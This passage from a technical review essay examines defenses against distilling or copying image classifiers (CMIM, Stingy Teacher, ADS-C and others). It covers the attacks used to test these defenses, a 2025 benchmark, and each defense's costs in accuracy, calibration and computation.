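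Newer image classifiers do not fit that account. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent families, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found all three underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. If that error is all underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%, compared with a median of 99.4% for the CIFAR-100 teacher.

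A teacher like this leaves far more probability below the top class. The penalty would start to work at lower strengths, and undefended soft labels would probably help a student more, so the defense would have more to protect. But with smaller margins, the limit would also reduce the strength more often. An owner can calculate how often from the outputs of the teacher and the proxy, before training any student. Ullah and Khojasteh have not yet tested ADS-C on modern architectures, so how much a student would still lose is unknown.

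## How the designs fare against students that adapt

A student trained only on ADS-C's top classes does about as well as a student of the undefended teacher, and the Safe Distillation Box's lock had almost no effect on one student at $T = 1$. In both cases the protection disappears when the student's trainer changes one setting. Researchers have also developed training methods aimed at defended teachers. In 2025 Ye and colleagues used several of these methods to compare CMIM with seven other defenses, and their benchmark is the main evidence that CMIM teachers are undistillable.

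### Ways around a defense

Markov knowledge distillation, by Yang and Ye, puts a learned transformation between the teacher and the student. In probability theory, a Markov transform is a table of transition probabilities. It might move 90% of the probability the teacher gives "ship" to "dog" and leave the rest in place. If a nasty teacher regularly raises "ship" where a normal teacher would raise "dog", training can find entries that undo the swap, even if the student's trainer doesn't know how the defense works. Yang and Ye report that the method also improved on standard distillation by a large margin with a normal teacher.

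In 2023, Keser and Toreyin devised the attack that gives every image of a class the same target, the average of the teacher's outputs for that class. They attributed the harm a nasty teacher does to students to false peaks in its outputs. If the output for one cat image has a false peak at "ship" and the output for another has one at "truck", averaging over many cat images flattens both peaks.

High-temperature training, one of Jandial and colleagues' two procedures, shrinks the false peaks instead. Suppose a nasty teacher gives a cat photograph the logits 10 for cat, 9 for ship, 1 for dog and 0 for fox and truck. At $T = 4$, ship gets a probability of 0.38 and dog only 0.05. At $T = 50$, they get 0.220 and 0.188. Cat is then barely ahead of ship, so the trainer mixes these probabilities with the true label. An equal mix gives 0.61 for cat, 0.11 for ship and about 0.09 for each of the others.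 This is close to a label-smoothing target, so the student can beat label smoothing only if the slight remaining differences are useful.

Decoupled distillation, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2022 for ordinary teachers, splits the distillation loss into two parts:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = D(b_p\,\|\,b_q) + (1-p_t)\,D(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

Here $p_t$ is the teacher's probability for the target class, $b_p$ is the pair $(p_t, 1-p_t)$, and $\hat p$ contains the non-target probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The terms with $q$ are the same quantities for the student. The standard loss weights the non-target part by $1-p_t$, which is small when the teacher is confident. The decoupled loss replaces that factor with a fixed weight, which was 4 or 8 in Ye and colleagues' tests. For the original cat photograph at $T = 4$, $1-p_t$ is 0.46, so a weight of 4 makes the non-target part count almost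 nine times as much. This increases both the benefit to the student when those probabilities are accurate and the harm when they are corrupted.

Relational distillation lets the student learn from the teacher without matching its numbers. DIST, the version that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, compares the two sets of predictions by their correlation, which ignores differences of scale. The teacher's output for the cat at $T = 4$ was 0.54, 0.20, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04. A student that returned 0.37, 0.20, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.12 would correlate perfectly with it.

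Ye and colleagues added standard distillation and Knockoff Nets, a 2019 attack by Orekondy and colleagues that sends images to the teacher and trains a new network on its answers.

### The 2025 benchmark

The seven earlier defenses were the nasty teacher, the semantic nasty teacher, the Stingy Teacher, label smoothing, MAD and two other methods that distort a finished network's outputs. Ye and colleagues tested four teacher-student pairings on CIFAR-100, two on TinyImageNet and two on ImageNet. Only CMIM and the Stingy Teacher appear in all eight pairings. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of the seven knockoff students in each pairing.

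| Dataset | Teacher and student | Label-smoothing student | Nasty | Semantic nasty | Stingy | CMIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, VGG11 | 71.94 | 73.44 | 72.28 | 72.09 | 71.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.83 | 73.17 | 72.67 | 72.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, VGG11 | 71.94 | 72.03 | 72.32 | 72.13 | 71.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 79.26 | 78.82 | 79.02 | 78.64 |
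| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 64.67 | – | 64.12 | 63.28 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 61.55 | – | 61.36 | 60.58 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 70.89 | – | – | 71.02 | 70.69 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | 70.93 | – | – | 71.25 | 70.86 |

(The paper lists 72.06 as the best result for the first semantic nasty teacher, but its own entry for Markov distillation is 72.28. It also gives the label-smoothing student in the first TinyImageNet pairing as 63.53 in the CMIM row and 63.56 elsewhere.)

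In all 38 pairings across the seven earlier defenses, at least one knockoff student beat the label-smoothing student, though the methods differed greatly in how often they succeeded. Against CMIM, no knockoff student beat the label-smoothing student in any of eight pairings, with seven methods tried in each.

| Method | Wins against earlier defenses, of 38 | Wins against CMIM, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
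| Markov distillation | 34 | 0 |
| Standard distillation | 16 | 0 |
| Averaging by class | 12 | 0 |
| Decoupled distillation | 10 | 0 |
| DIST | 4 | 0 |
| High-temperature training | 4 | 0 |
| Knockoff Nets | 0 | 0 |

Decoupled distillation was the most erratic method. It produced the best student in six of the 38 pairings and left the student below 13% accuracy in five others. It never collapsed against CMIM. Excluding Knockoff Nets, every student of a CMIM teacher finished within about three points of label smoothing, as one would expect from a defense that removes information instead of planting false information.

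Ye and colleagues may not have tested high-temperature training fairly. They ran it at a temperature of 20, while Jandial and colleagues used temperatures above 50. Ye and colleagues also left out Jandial and colleagues' second procedure, which averages several networks to recover the resemblances between classes.

### Comparing CMIM with the other defenses

The strongest evidence for CMIM is its comparison with the other defended teachers, which does not involve the label-smoothing student. In each of the eight pairings, the best student of the CMIM teacher was less accurate than the best student of every other defended teacher. It was 0.14 to 0.84 points less accurate than the Stingy Teacher's best student, with an average difference of 0.42.

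CMIM is unlikely to have come first on all five of the benchmark's distinct teachers by luck. Ye and colleagues trained two of the teachers with eight defenses each, two with five each and one with two. If all the defenses were equally good, CMIM would come first on all five teachers about once in 3,200 tries. This calculation assumes that the researchers put the same effort into every defense, which is hard to check in a paper that introduces one of them.

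The results for Markov distillation support the same conclusion. On average, its students beat the label-smoothing student by 0.29 points when the teacher was a Stingy Teacher, but fell 0.60 points short of it in the same eight pairings when the teacher was a CMIM one. CMIM teachers seem to give these students less to learn from.

The stronger claim that these teachers give the students nothing depends on the comparison with label smoothing, where the margins are much thinner.

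### Margins of a tenth of a point

CMIM's best knockoff student scored 0.03 to 0.25 points below the label-smoothing student. Most results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are averages of three runs. In three of the four CIFAR-100 pairings, the best knockoff student's score varied by 0.21 to 0.28 points between runs, more than the margin of 0.07 to 0.12. Only the first TinyImageNet pairing has a margin that is large compared with its reported spread. The ImageNet results don't include a spread.

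The choice of baseline matters at this scale. Ye and colleagues say they picked, from 13 smoothing strengths, one that beat all knockoff students. They cannot mean every student in the benchmark, because many of those beat the baseline. If they mean CMIM's students, the baseline's win over all of them is partly a result of how it was chosen, since a baseline that lost to any of them would not have been picked.

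A more charitable reading is that the baseline is the best result from the 13 strengths. Someone with labeled data would also pick the best strength, but picking it on the test images slightly inflates the baseline's score. Even if all 13 strengths were equally good, the best would look better than average by about 1.7 standard errors. For the ShuffleNetV2 student on CIFAR-100, that is about 0.17 points, more than the baseline's winning margin of 0.12. Most of the knockoff methods ran with a single setting, so their students got no such help. The earlier defenses were tested against the same demanding baseline, and knockoff students beat it in all 38 cases. The margin was 0.25 points or less in 17 of them, so many of the earlier defenses' defeats are as uncertain as CMIM's victories.

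Ye and colleagues noted that the VGG11 student distilled from the CMIM ResNet-50 with DIST might overtake the baseline if the spread were added to its average. To address this concern about noise, they retrained both students with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training.

| Seed | Label smoothing | DIST with the CMIM teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.28 | 72.01 | 0.27 |
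| 2 | 71.83 | 71.74 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 72.06 | 71.93 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 72.25 | 72.12 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 71.53 | 71.27 | 0.26 |

The label-smoothing student won all five comparisons, by 0.18 points on average. This is better evidence than the main table, because the two students' scores rise and fall together across seeds, and comparing them seed by seed removes most of that shared noise. If the students were equally good, the chance of either one winning all five would be only 1 in 16.

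The same figures also show how noisy the main table is. The label-smoothing VGG11 student had a reported spread of 0.09 over three runs, but its standard deviation over these five is 0.31, which is larger than any of CMIM's eight margins. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points with the usual error rates would take well over 100 unmatched runs of each student, or about six matched pairs. Matching the seeds in all eight pairings would therefore be feasible, at least on the smaller datasets, but the reply covers only one pairing and one method.

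### How much there was to steal

The pairing of a ResNet-50 teacher with a ResNet-18 student is a weak test of whether a defense can protect a valuable teacher. With label smoothing and no teacher, the student reached 78.76% accuracy, slightly above the CMIM teacher's 78.72%. A company that could train the smaller network to that level would have little reason to copy the larger one. Distillation can still help in such a case, as the same ResNet-18 reached 79.37% with a label-smoothed ResNet-50 that was only 78.45% accurate.

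A more serious problem is that the benchmark has no control group of students trained from an undefended teacher, so it cannot show how much CMIM reduced student accuracy. The published table cannot even show whether CMIM meets Jandial and colleagues' definition of a defense, which requires that the student be less accurate than it would have been with the undefended teacher.

The nearest substitute for an undefended teacher is the Stingy Teacher, an ordinary network that returns only its top classes. On CIFAR-100, its best students beat label smoothing by only 0.02 to 0.26 points. If an undefended teacher would have done no better, CMIM had almost nothing to protect in those four pairings. Other networks can produce larger gains. In Ye and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a VGG-8 student gained 3.45 points from an ordinary ResNet-50. Repeating that test with a CMIM ResNet-50 would be much more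 informative than another comparison with a margin of a tenth of a point.

### Attacks designed for CMIM

Yang and Ye, Jandial and colleagues, and Keser and Toreyin all designed their methods with the nasty teacher in mind. The other methods are older or assume a cooperative teacher. None of the seven exploits how CMIM works, and no later paper appears to have attacked CMIM or repeated its experiments. Fang and colleagues, who applied the idea of minimizing CMI to language models in 2026, do not test or cite CMIM.

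One simple attack would start from the label-smoothing student and add a little of the teacher:

$$L = H(y^{LS}, q) + w\,T^2 D(p_T\,\|\,q_T)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the label-smoothing student. A trainer who tries several values of $w$ and keeps the best on held-out images should therefore never do noticeably worse than label smoothing, and will do better if the teacher's outputs still contain useful information. Ye and colleagues instead ran standard distillation with a fixed weight of 0.9 on the teacher. If a teacher's outputs contain only a little useful information, a weight that large may hurt the student more than that information helps, so a student that does worse than label smoothing at 0.9 could still do better at 0.1.

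A second attack would magnify the differences that CMIM leaves behind. Suppose a defended teacher returns (0.99, 0.0052, 0.0048) for one cat and (0.99, 0.0048, 0.0052) for another, with the classes again cat, dog and fox. The CMI of these outputs never exceeds about 0.000025 nats at any temperature, so CMIM's penalty would hardly notice them. But a power transform scales the whole output at once. A trainer who knows the labels can leave the average of the class alone and stretch only the deviations from it:

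$$\log \tilde p(x) = m_y + \gamma\,\bigl[\log p(x) - m_y\bigr] + \text{constant}$$

Here $m_y$ is the average log-probability for class $y$, and the constant makes the result sum to one. With $\gamma = 17$, the first cat's output becomes (0.9876, 0.0098, 0.0025). The ratio of dog to fox grows from 1.08 to 3.9, and the CMI is nearly 300 times what it was at $T = 1$.

Markov distillation would not increase the differences between the teacher's outputs if its transformation is an ordinary Markov transform. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same table of transition probabilities never increases the KL divergence between them. Markov distillation, the most successful method in the benchmark, may therefore be unsuited to a teacher whose outputs differ too little.

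Stretching might fail too, because the tiny differences it magnifies could be leftover noise from training that has nothing to do with which cats look like dogs. The owner could also easily block it by rounding to three decimals. Every non-target probability in the example then becomes 0.005, and no value of $\gamma$ can recover the differences. A few days of computing could probably show whether CMIM needs such rounding.

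### Students without labels

Every method in the benchmark uses true labels, with the possible exception of Knockoff Nets. It is plausible that an attacker has the training images. Jandial and colleagues point out that data vendors may sell the same images to others, datasets leak, and many private collections resemble public ones. But many attackers will have few labels or none, and CMIM was not designed to stop them.

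Knockoff Nets, as Ye and colleagues describe it, trains only on the teacher's answers, so it comes closest to this case. The defenses rank differently against it. With a VGG16 teacher and a VGG11 student, Knockoff Nets reached 66.89% against CMIM, more than against any of the other seven defenses. It also did best against CMIM with the ResNet-50 teacher on TinyImageNet, where it reached 56.91%, and with the MobileNetV2 student on ImageNet, where the only other defense compared was the Stingy Teacher. In the remaining five pairings, it did better against at least one other defense than against CMIM.

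All these students score below the label-smoothing student, but 66.89% is still about nine-tenths of the VGG16 teacher's accuracy. Some earlier defenses did far better against Knockoff Nets. One that distorts the outputs with a small generating network held its students to between 2.57% and 45.98% on CIFAR-100. That defense is meant to preserve the teacher's accuracy, so an attacker who noticed the damage could probably train on the top classes instead.

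An attacker with a few labels falls between these cases and perhaps needs a teacher most. In the 2024 experiments on raising CMI, when the researchers left a single class out of the student's training images, a high-CMI teacher raised accuracy on that class from 0% to as much as 84%. The same experiment could be run with a CMIM teacher. If CMIM removes what such students rely on, the student should learn almost nothing about the missing class. This test might show a large effect instead of a tenth of a point, and the result could favor CMIM.

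### New images and larger teachers

CMIM tightens the clusters of outputs on the training images, which the benchmark's students also appear to have used, but the clusters cannot stay that tight on new images. The CMIM ResNet-50 misclassifies about 21% of the CIFAR-100 test images, and its outputs are confident, with an average entropy of only 0.102 nats. For a class of average difficulty, the mean output therefore gives the right class a probability of roughly 0.79, so its entropy is at least 0.51 nats. Subtracting the average entropy leaves a CMI of about 0.4 nats, compared with 0.0085 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on its training images.

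Most of that variation comes from mistakes, but some may come from images that are ambiguous to the teacher, which are the ones that could teach a student how classes resemble each other. An attacker could create such images by blending pictures of a cat and a dog in different proportions and recording where the teacher's prediction changes. The benchmark does not include such queries.

It also does not include a teacher much larger than ResNet-50. A larger teacher would not necessarily be a harder test, even if it has more knowledge to extract. According to AlphaGalileo's *Key findings illustrating dark knowledge to facilitate powerful distillation* (2026), a team led by De-Chuan Zhan found that the variance of a teacher's non-target probabilities first rises and then falls as the teacher grows. Once it falls, students learn less, even from an undefended teacher. A very large CMIM teacher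 might therefore resist distillation for reasons unrelated to CMIM, so the test would need an undefended teacher of the same size for comparison. The team also found that the ranking of the outputs stays the same as teachers grow, and it proposes adjusting the temperature to compensate for the lower variance. Someone training a knockoff student could do the same.

### Standards for testing a defense

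Researchers who study adversarial examples expect anyone who proposes a defense to test it with attacks designed specifically against it. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote in 2025 that model stealing research still needs comparable guidelines for defenses. Their own recommendations are for attacks, and they ask researchers to state what data the attacker has, what the teacher returns, which networks were pretrained and how many queries the attack uses, and to report fidelity along with accuracy.

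The CMIM benchmark meets only part of this. It names the datasets, networks and attack settings but reports neither fidelity nor the number of queries. Training on CIFAR-100 took 200 passes through the data, so a student that saw freshly cropped images in each pass would have sent the teacher 10 million queries, while most of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000. A limit on queries might stop some of the knockoff students that beat the earlier defenses, although a trainer could save the teacher's answers from the first pass and reuse them.

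Oliynyk and colleagues also observe that attacks with generous assumptions about the attacker are more useful for testing a defense, because they show the worst case. For CMIM, the worst case would be an attacker who knows the training method, has the labeled images and can tune every setting.

A fair test of a defense that makes the teacher less accurate must also limit how much accuracy the owner may give up. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) does this for antidistillation sampling, the method behind ADS-C, by considering only defense strengths at which the teacher still solves at least 70% of GSM8K math problems. Within that range, the defense lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%.

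## What the defenses cost in accuracy, calibration and computation

How much a defense harms honest customers depends on how they use the classifier's outputs. Some read only the top class. Others act on its confidence, for example by sending every answer below 90% to a person for checking. Still others use the whole probability vector, perhaps to combine it with other evidence. A defense that leaves the top class unchanged can still mislead customers who rely on the confidence or the full vector.

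### Customers who read only the top class

The Stingy Teacher and ADS-C never change the top class, so customers who use only that class lose no accuracy. SDB lowers their accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100, and CMIM may raise it. The table gives accuracies in percent from Ye and colleagues.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | Nasty | Label smoothing | CMIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 73.75 | 73.75 | 73.90 | 73.84 |
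| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 77.81 | 77.31 | 78.45 | 78.72 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 | 65.39 | 65.23 | 65.45 | 65.99 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50 | 66.14 | 66.06 | 66.09 | 66.93 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.31 | – | – | 73.69 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15 | – | – | 76.40 |

Ye and colleagues write that CMIM gives the most accurate defended networks, which is true except for VGG16, where label smoothing does slightly better.

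The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the CMIM ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 77.93% instead of 78.72%. Ordinary training is at 77.81% in both tables, so the gain is either 0.91 points or 0.12. Different training runs or penalty weights could explain the 0.79-point discrepancy, but it is larger than the gains of eight of the ten networks in the second table. Across all ten networks, the gains range from 0.05 points for ResNet-101 to 1.32 for SqueezeNet, with a median of 0.26.

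The way the researchers chose their settings also affects the comparison. For CMIM, they accepted only penalty weights that did not reduce accuracy. For the nasty teacher, they tried three weights and used the strongest one that lowered accuracy by less than about half a point. The nasty ResNet-50 lost 0.50 points on CIFAR-100. If they chose the weights using the test images, that selection partly explains why CMIM shows no loss. CMIM seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all, but the evidence that it reliably improves accuracy is weaker.

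### Why concentrated outputs might be more accurate

Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to tighter clusters, which they say make classes easier to tell apart. Tightness alone cannot be enough, because a classifier that returned the same probabilities for every image would have a CMI of zero but be right only about 1% of the time on CIFAR-100. The cross-entropy term has to keep each class's cluster near the correct label.

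The idea goes back to Yang and colleagues, who linked error rates on ImageNet to CMI divided by the separation between classes. However, mistakes raise CMI. The hard-label teacher that called 20% of cats dogs had a CMI of 0.50 nats for cats. At 10% it would be 0.33, and at 5% it would be 0.20. A more accurate classifier therefore tends to look more concentrated on new images, even if concentration did not cause the accuracy. Yang and colleagues also prove that the chance of drawing a wrong label from the outputs never exceeds the average cross-entropy, because $1-p \le -\ln p$. This bound justifies training on cross-entropy but does not involve concentration.

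Training experiments are better evidence because they change the concentration and then measure accuracy. *Normalized Conditional Mutual Information Surrogate Loss for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2026) replaces cross-entropy with the normalized measure and reports a 2.77% gain in accuracy on ImageNet. But unlike CMIM's loss, this one also rewards separation between classes, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from concentration.

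### Customers who act on the confidence

Ye and colleagues measured calibration for one network, the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.81 | 9.42 |
| CMIM | 78.72 | 11.24 |
| Nasty | 77.31 | 16.47 |
| Label smoothing | 78.45 | 21.48 |

The CMIM paper describes the method's calibration as "on par" with that of ordinary training, but its calibration error is 1.82 points higher, an increase of about a fifth. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone would typically move such a difference by about half a point, so the two trained networks probably do differ. It is unknown whether other training runs would show the same gap. It would be fairer to describe CMIM's calibration as somewhat worse than that of ordinary training and much better than that of the other two defenses.

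The label-smoothing result is surprising because Müller and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 2.4%. Ye and colleagues' smoothed network was probably underconfident. If it were overconfident throughout, its average confidence would have to be 99.9%, but its training targets gave the correct class a probability of only about 95%.

These figures also conflict with the average entropies in the same paper, 0.064 for ordinary training and 0.102 for CMIM. An output with top probability $p$ has an entropy of at least $2\ln 2\,(1-p)$ nats, so an average of 0.064 nats requires an average confidence of at least 95%. A network that confident and only 77.81% accurate would have an ECE of at least 17%, not the reported 9.42%. Using base-2 or base-10 logarithms doesn't remove the conflict. The entropies may be fractions of the maximum possible value, or the ECE may cover only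 three classes, as the table's caption seems to suggest. If the entropies are fractions, the CMIM teacher's CMI on new images need only be about 0.04 nats, not the 0.4 obtained by reading them as nats.

An owner can often repair calibration with little computation by choosing a temperature on held-out images. This leaves the top class unchanged and does not help anyone train a student, because they can already apply any temperature themselves. A comparison of the four networks after this adjustment would be more useful to an owner than the table above.

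Jingwen Ye and colleagues report no calibration measure for SDB. Its training keeps the plain outputs close to the keyed ones at $T = 1$ but also flattens the keyed outputs, so the confidence values customers receive may well have changed.

#### An unchanged class with a changed confidence

The Stingy Teacher always raises the top probability, because it redistributes the removed probability among the remaining classes. For the cat photograph, keeping two classes raises the confidence only from 97.5% to 98.2%. But if the top two classes had 40% and 20%, it would raise the confidence from 40% to 67%. A customer who sends low-confidence answers to a person for review would then send fewer of them, even though the classifier would be no more accurate.

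ADS-C usually has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. When its limit applies, the top class ends up only 0.05 above the second most likely class in log-probability. That makes it 1.05 times as likely, so its probability cannot exceed 51.3%. This happens to nearly every image whose top class would have changed without the limit, so Ullah and Khojasteh's measurements of those changes show how often customers receive a near-tie.

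| Requested strength | CIFAR-100: student's loss | CIFAR-100: near-ties | CIFAR-10: student's loss | CIFAR-10: near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 points | about 26% | 5.0 points | about 15% |
| 1 | 10.2 points | over half | 16.7 points | just under half |
| 3 | 17.4 points | over 80% | 29.6 points | over 80% |

At a strength of 3, the CIFAR-10 teacher is still right 92.7% of the time. But if 80% of its answers have a confidence of at most 51.3%, its average confidence cannot exceed 61%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) must be more than 30%. A customer who checks every answer with confidence below 90% by hand would then have to check at least 80% of them.

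Adjusting the temperature would not help much, because the teacher's output can be a near-tie both for an image it was almost certain about and for one it was unsure about, and no single temperature can distinguish the two. The owner could instead raise the safety floor. A floor of 2.2 would keep the top class about nine times as likely as its closest rival, except on images where its lead was smaller to begin with. Ullah and Khojasteh tested floors only up to 0.2, where the student's accuracy rose by at most 2.9 points, so it is unknown how much protection would remain at 2.2.

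### Customers who use the whole vector

Suppose the cat photograph comes from a place where foxes are 1,000 times as common as any other class. An ordinary teacher gives "cat" 0.975 and "fox" 0.0066. Multiplying the fox probability by 1,000 and rescaling raises it to 0.87. A Stingy Teacher that keeps only cat and dog gives "fox" zero, and reweighting by any other evidence leaves it at zero.

Log loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true class, puts a number on the problem. For this photograph:

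| True class | Ordinary teacher | Stingy Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Dog | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Fox | 5.02 | infinite |

The dog's loss hardly changes because its probability rises only slightly. One image like the fox makes the average loss infinite, even over a million images. Evaluation software often hides this by replacing zero with a tiny number. If that number is $10^{-15}$, each such image has a loss of 34.5, and if 1% of the images are like this, they add 0.35 to the average. With $10^{-7}$ they would add only 0.16, so the score depends on an arbitrary choice by the programmer.

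The damage can also extend to a licensed partner. Anshumann and colleagues found that language models trained on truncated probabilities were less well calibrated.

Nasty and locked SDB teachers mislead these customers in another way, by giving high scores to unrelated classes. CMIM doesn't do this, but it removes differences between the outputs for different cat images, and a customer would need those differences to tell whether a particular cat looks like a fox. Some loss of usefulness to these customers is therefore inherent in the protection.

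#### Served fidelity as a price

Ullah and Khojasteh measure what ADS-C does to the full vector by its served fidelity, the average KL divergence from the teacher's own probabilities $p$ to the probabilities $\hat p$ that customers receive:

$$\text{average of } D(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

Despite the name, a higher value means a less faithful output. If the teacher's own probabilities were correct, the divergence would be the extra log loss the defense causes customers. At the recommended setting on CIFAR-100, it is 0.8 to 0.9 nats. An extra loss of 0.85 nats is equivalent to dividing the probability of the true class by 2.3. The altered cat output from earlier, with 46% for cat and 44% for ship, has a divergence of 0.79, so it is fairly typical.

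Divergence can be used to compare defenses that all leave accuracy unchanged. Ullah and Khojasteh added a softener, which lowers the top logit of overconfident outputs before the penalty applies. At the same low penalty strength, the version with the softener harmed students more, by up to 6.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.2 on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, the most aggressive softener caused a divergence of 0.49 nats before any penalty was applied. When both versions had a divergence of 0.9 nats, ADS-C without the softener harmed the CIFAR-100 student 3.8 points more than the version with it.

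Served fidelity has two weaknesses as a measure of what customers lose. It is infinite for a Stingy Teacher, even when the removed classes held less than 1% of the probability. It also uses the teacher's own outputs as the ideal, so lowering an overconfident teacher's confidence increases the divergence even though it may give customers better-calibrated probabilities. The measure isn't available for CMIM, because the network has no separate, undefended outputs to compare with.

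Ullah and Khojasteh argue that almost all of the harm falls on attackers, since an honest customer reads the label. They did not measure how customers use the probabilities, and they acknowledge that some applications, such as risk calibration, need all of them. An owner should probably ask customers whether they need the full set.

### Training time and cost per query

Defenses built into the weights require the training data and a new training run, but they add no computation to each query. Defenses applied to the outputs work with an already trained classifier. The table gives rough estimates of computation for CIFAR-100, in units of one ordinary training run. It assumes that a forward pass takes a third of the computation of a full training step.

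| Design | Extra training | Extra work per query |
|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher | 1.3 | None |
| SDB | 2.7 | None |
| Stingy Teacher | None | Ranking the logits |
| CMIM | 0.3 to 2.1 | None |
| ADS-C | 0.05 | About a third of the teacher's own |

The nasty teacher and SDB both need a normal network first. SDB then processes every image twice, with and without the key, and also runs two reference networks. CMIM can replace the ordinary training run, but an owner who has already trained a classifier must start again. Ye and colleagues tried four penalty weights, which requires four training runs.

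Ye and colleagues report that two CMIM runs on CIFAR-100 took 5 hours 13 minutes and 3 hours 25 minutes on a single V100 graphics card, which they call slightly longer than ordinary training. The increase depends on how many images the program uses to update the class averages before each step. One image per class would add about 26% to the computation, and eight per class, the number in the 2023 method, would triple the total. With 1,000 classes, as on ImageNet, one image per class would more than double the work of a 256-image batch.

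That also casts doubt on their claim that only two existing defenses, CMIM and the Stingy Teacher, can handle datasets as large as ImageNet. Label smoothing, which they count as a defense, adds almost no computation. Training a nasty teacher takes a little more computation than two ordinary training runs, which is a lot on ImageNet but still feasible.

For ADS-C, the owner trains only a small proxy, but each query requires two forward passes through it. These add substantial computation in the experiments because the teachers were small too. On CIFAR-100, the two passes through a 20-layer proxy add roughly a third to the computation of a 110-layer teacher. On CIFAR-10, where the teacher has 56 layers, they add about two-thirds. The share would shrink with a larger teacher if the proxy stayed small. The owner must also recalibrate the size of the step between the two proxy copies if new hardware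 or software changes how the server rounds its arithmetic.
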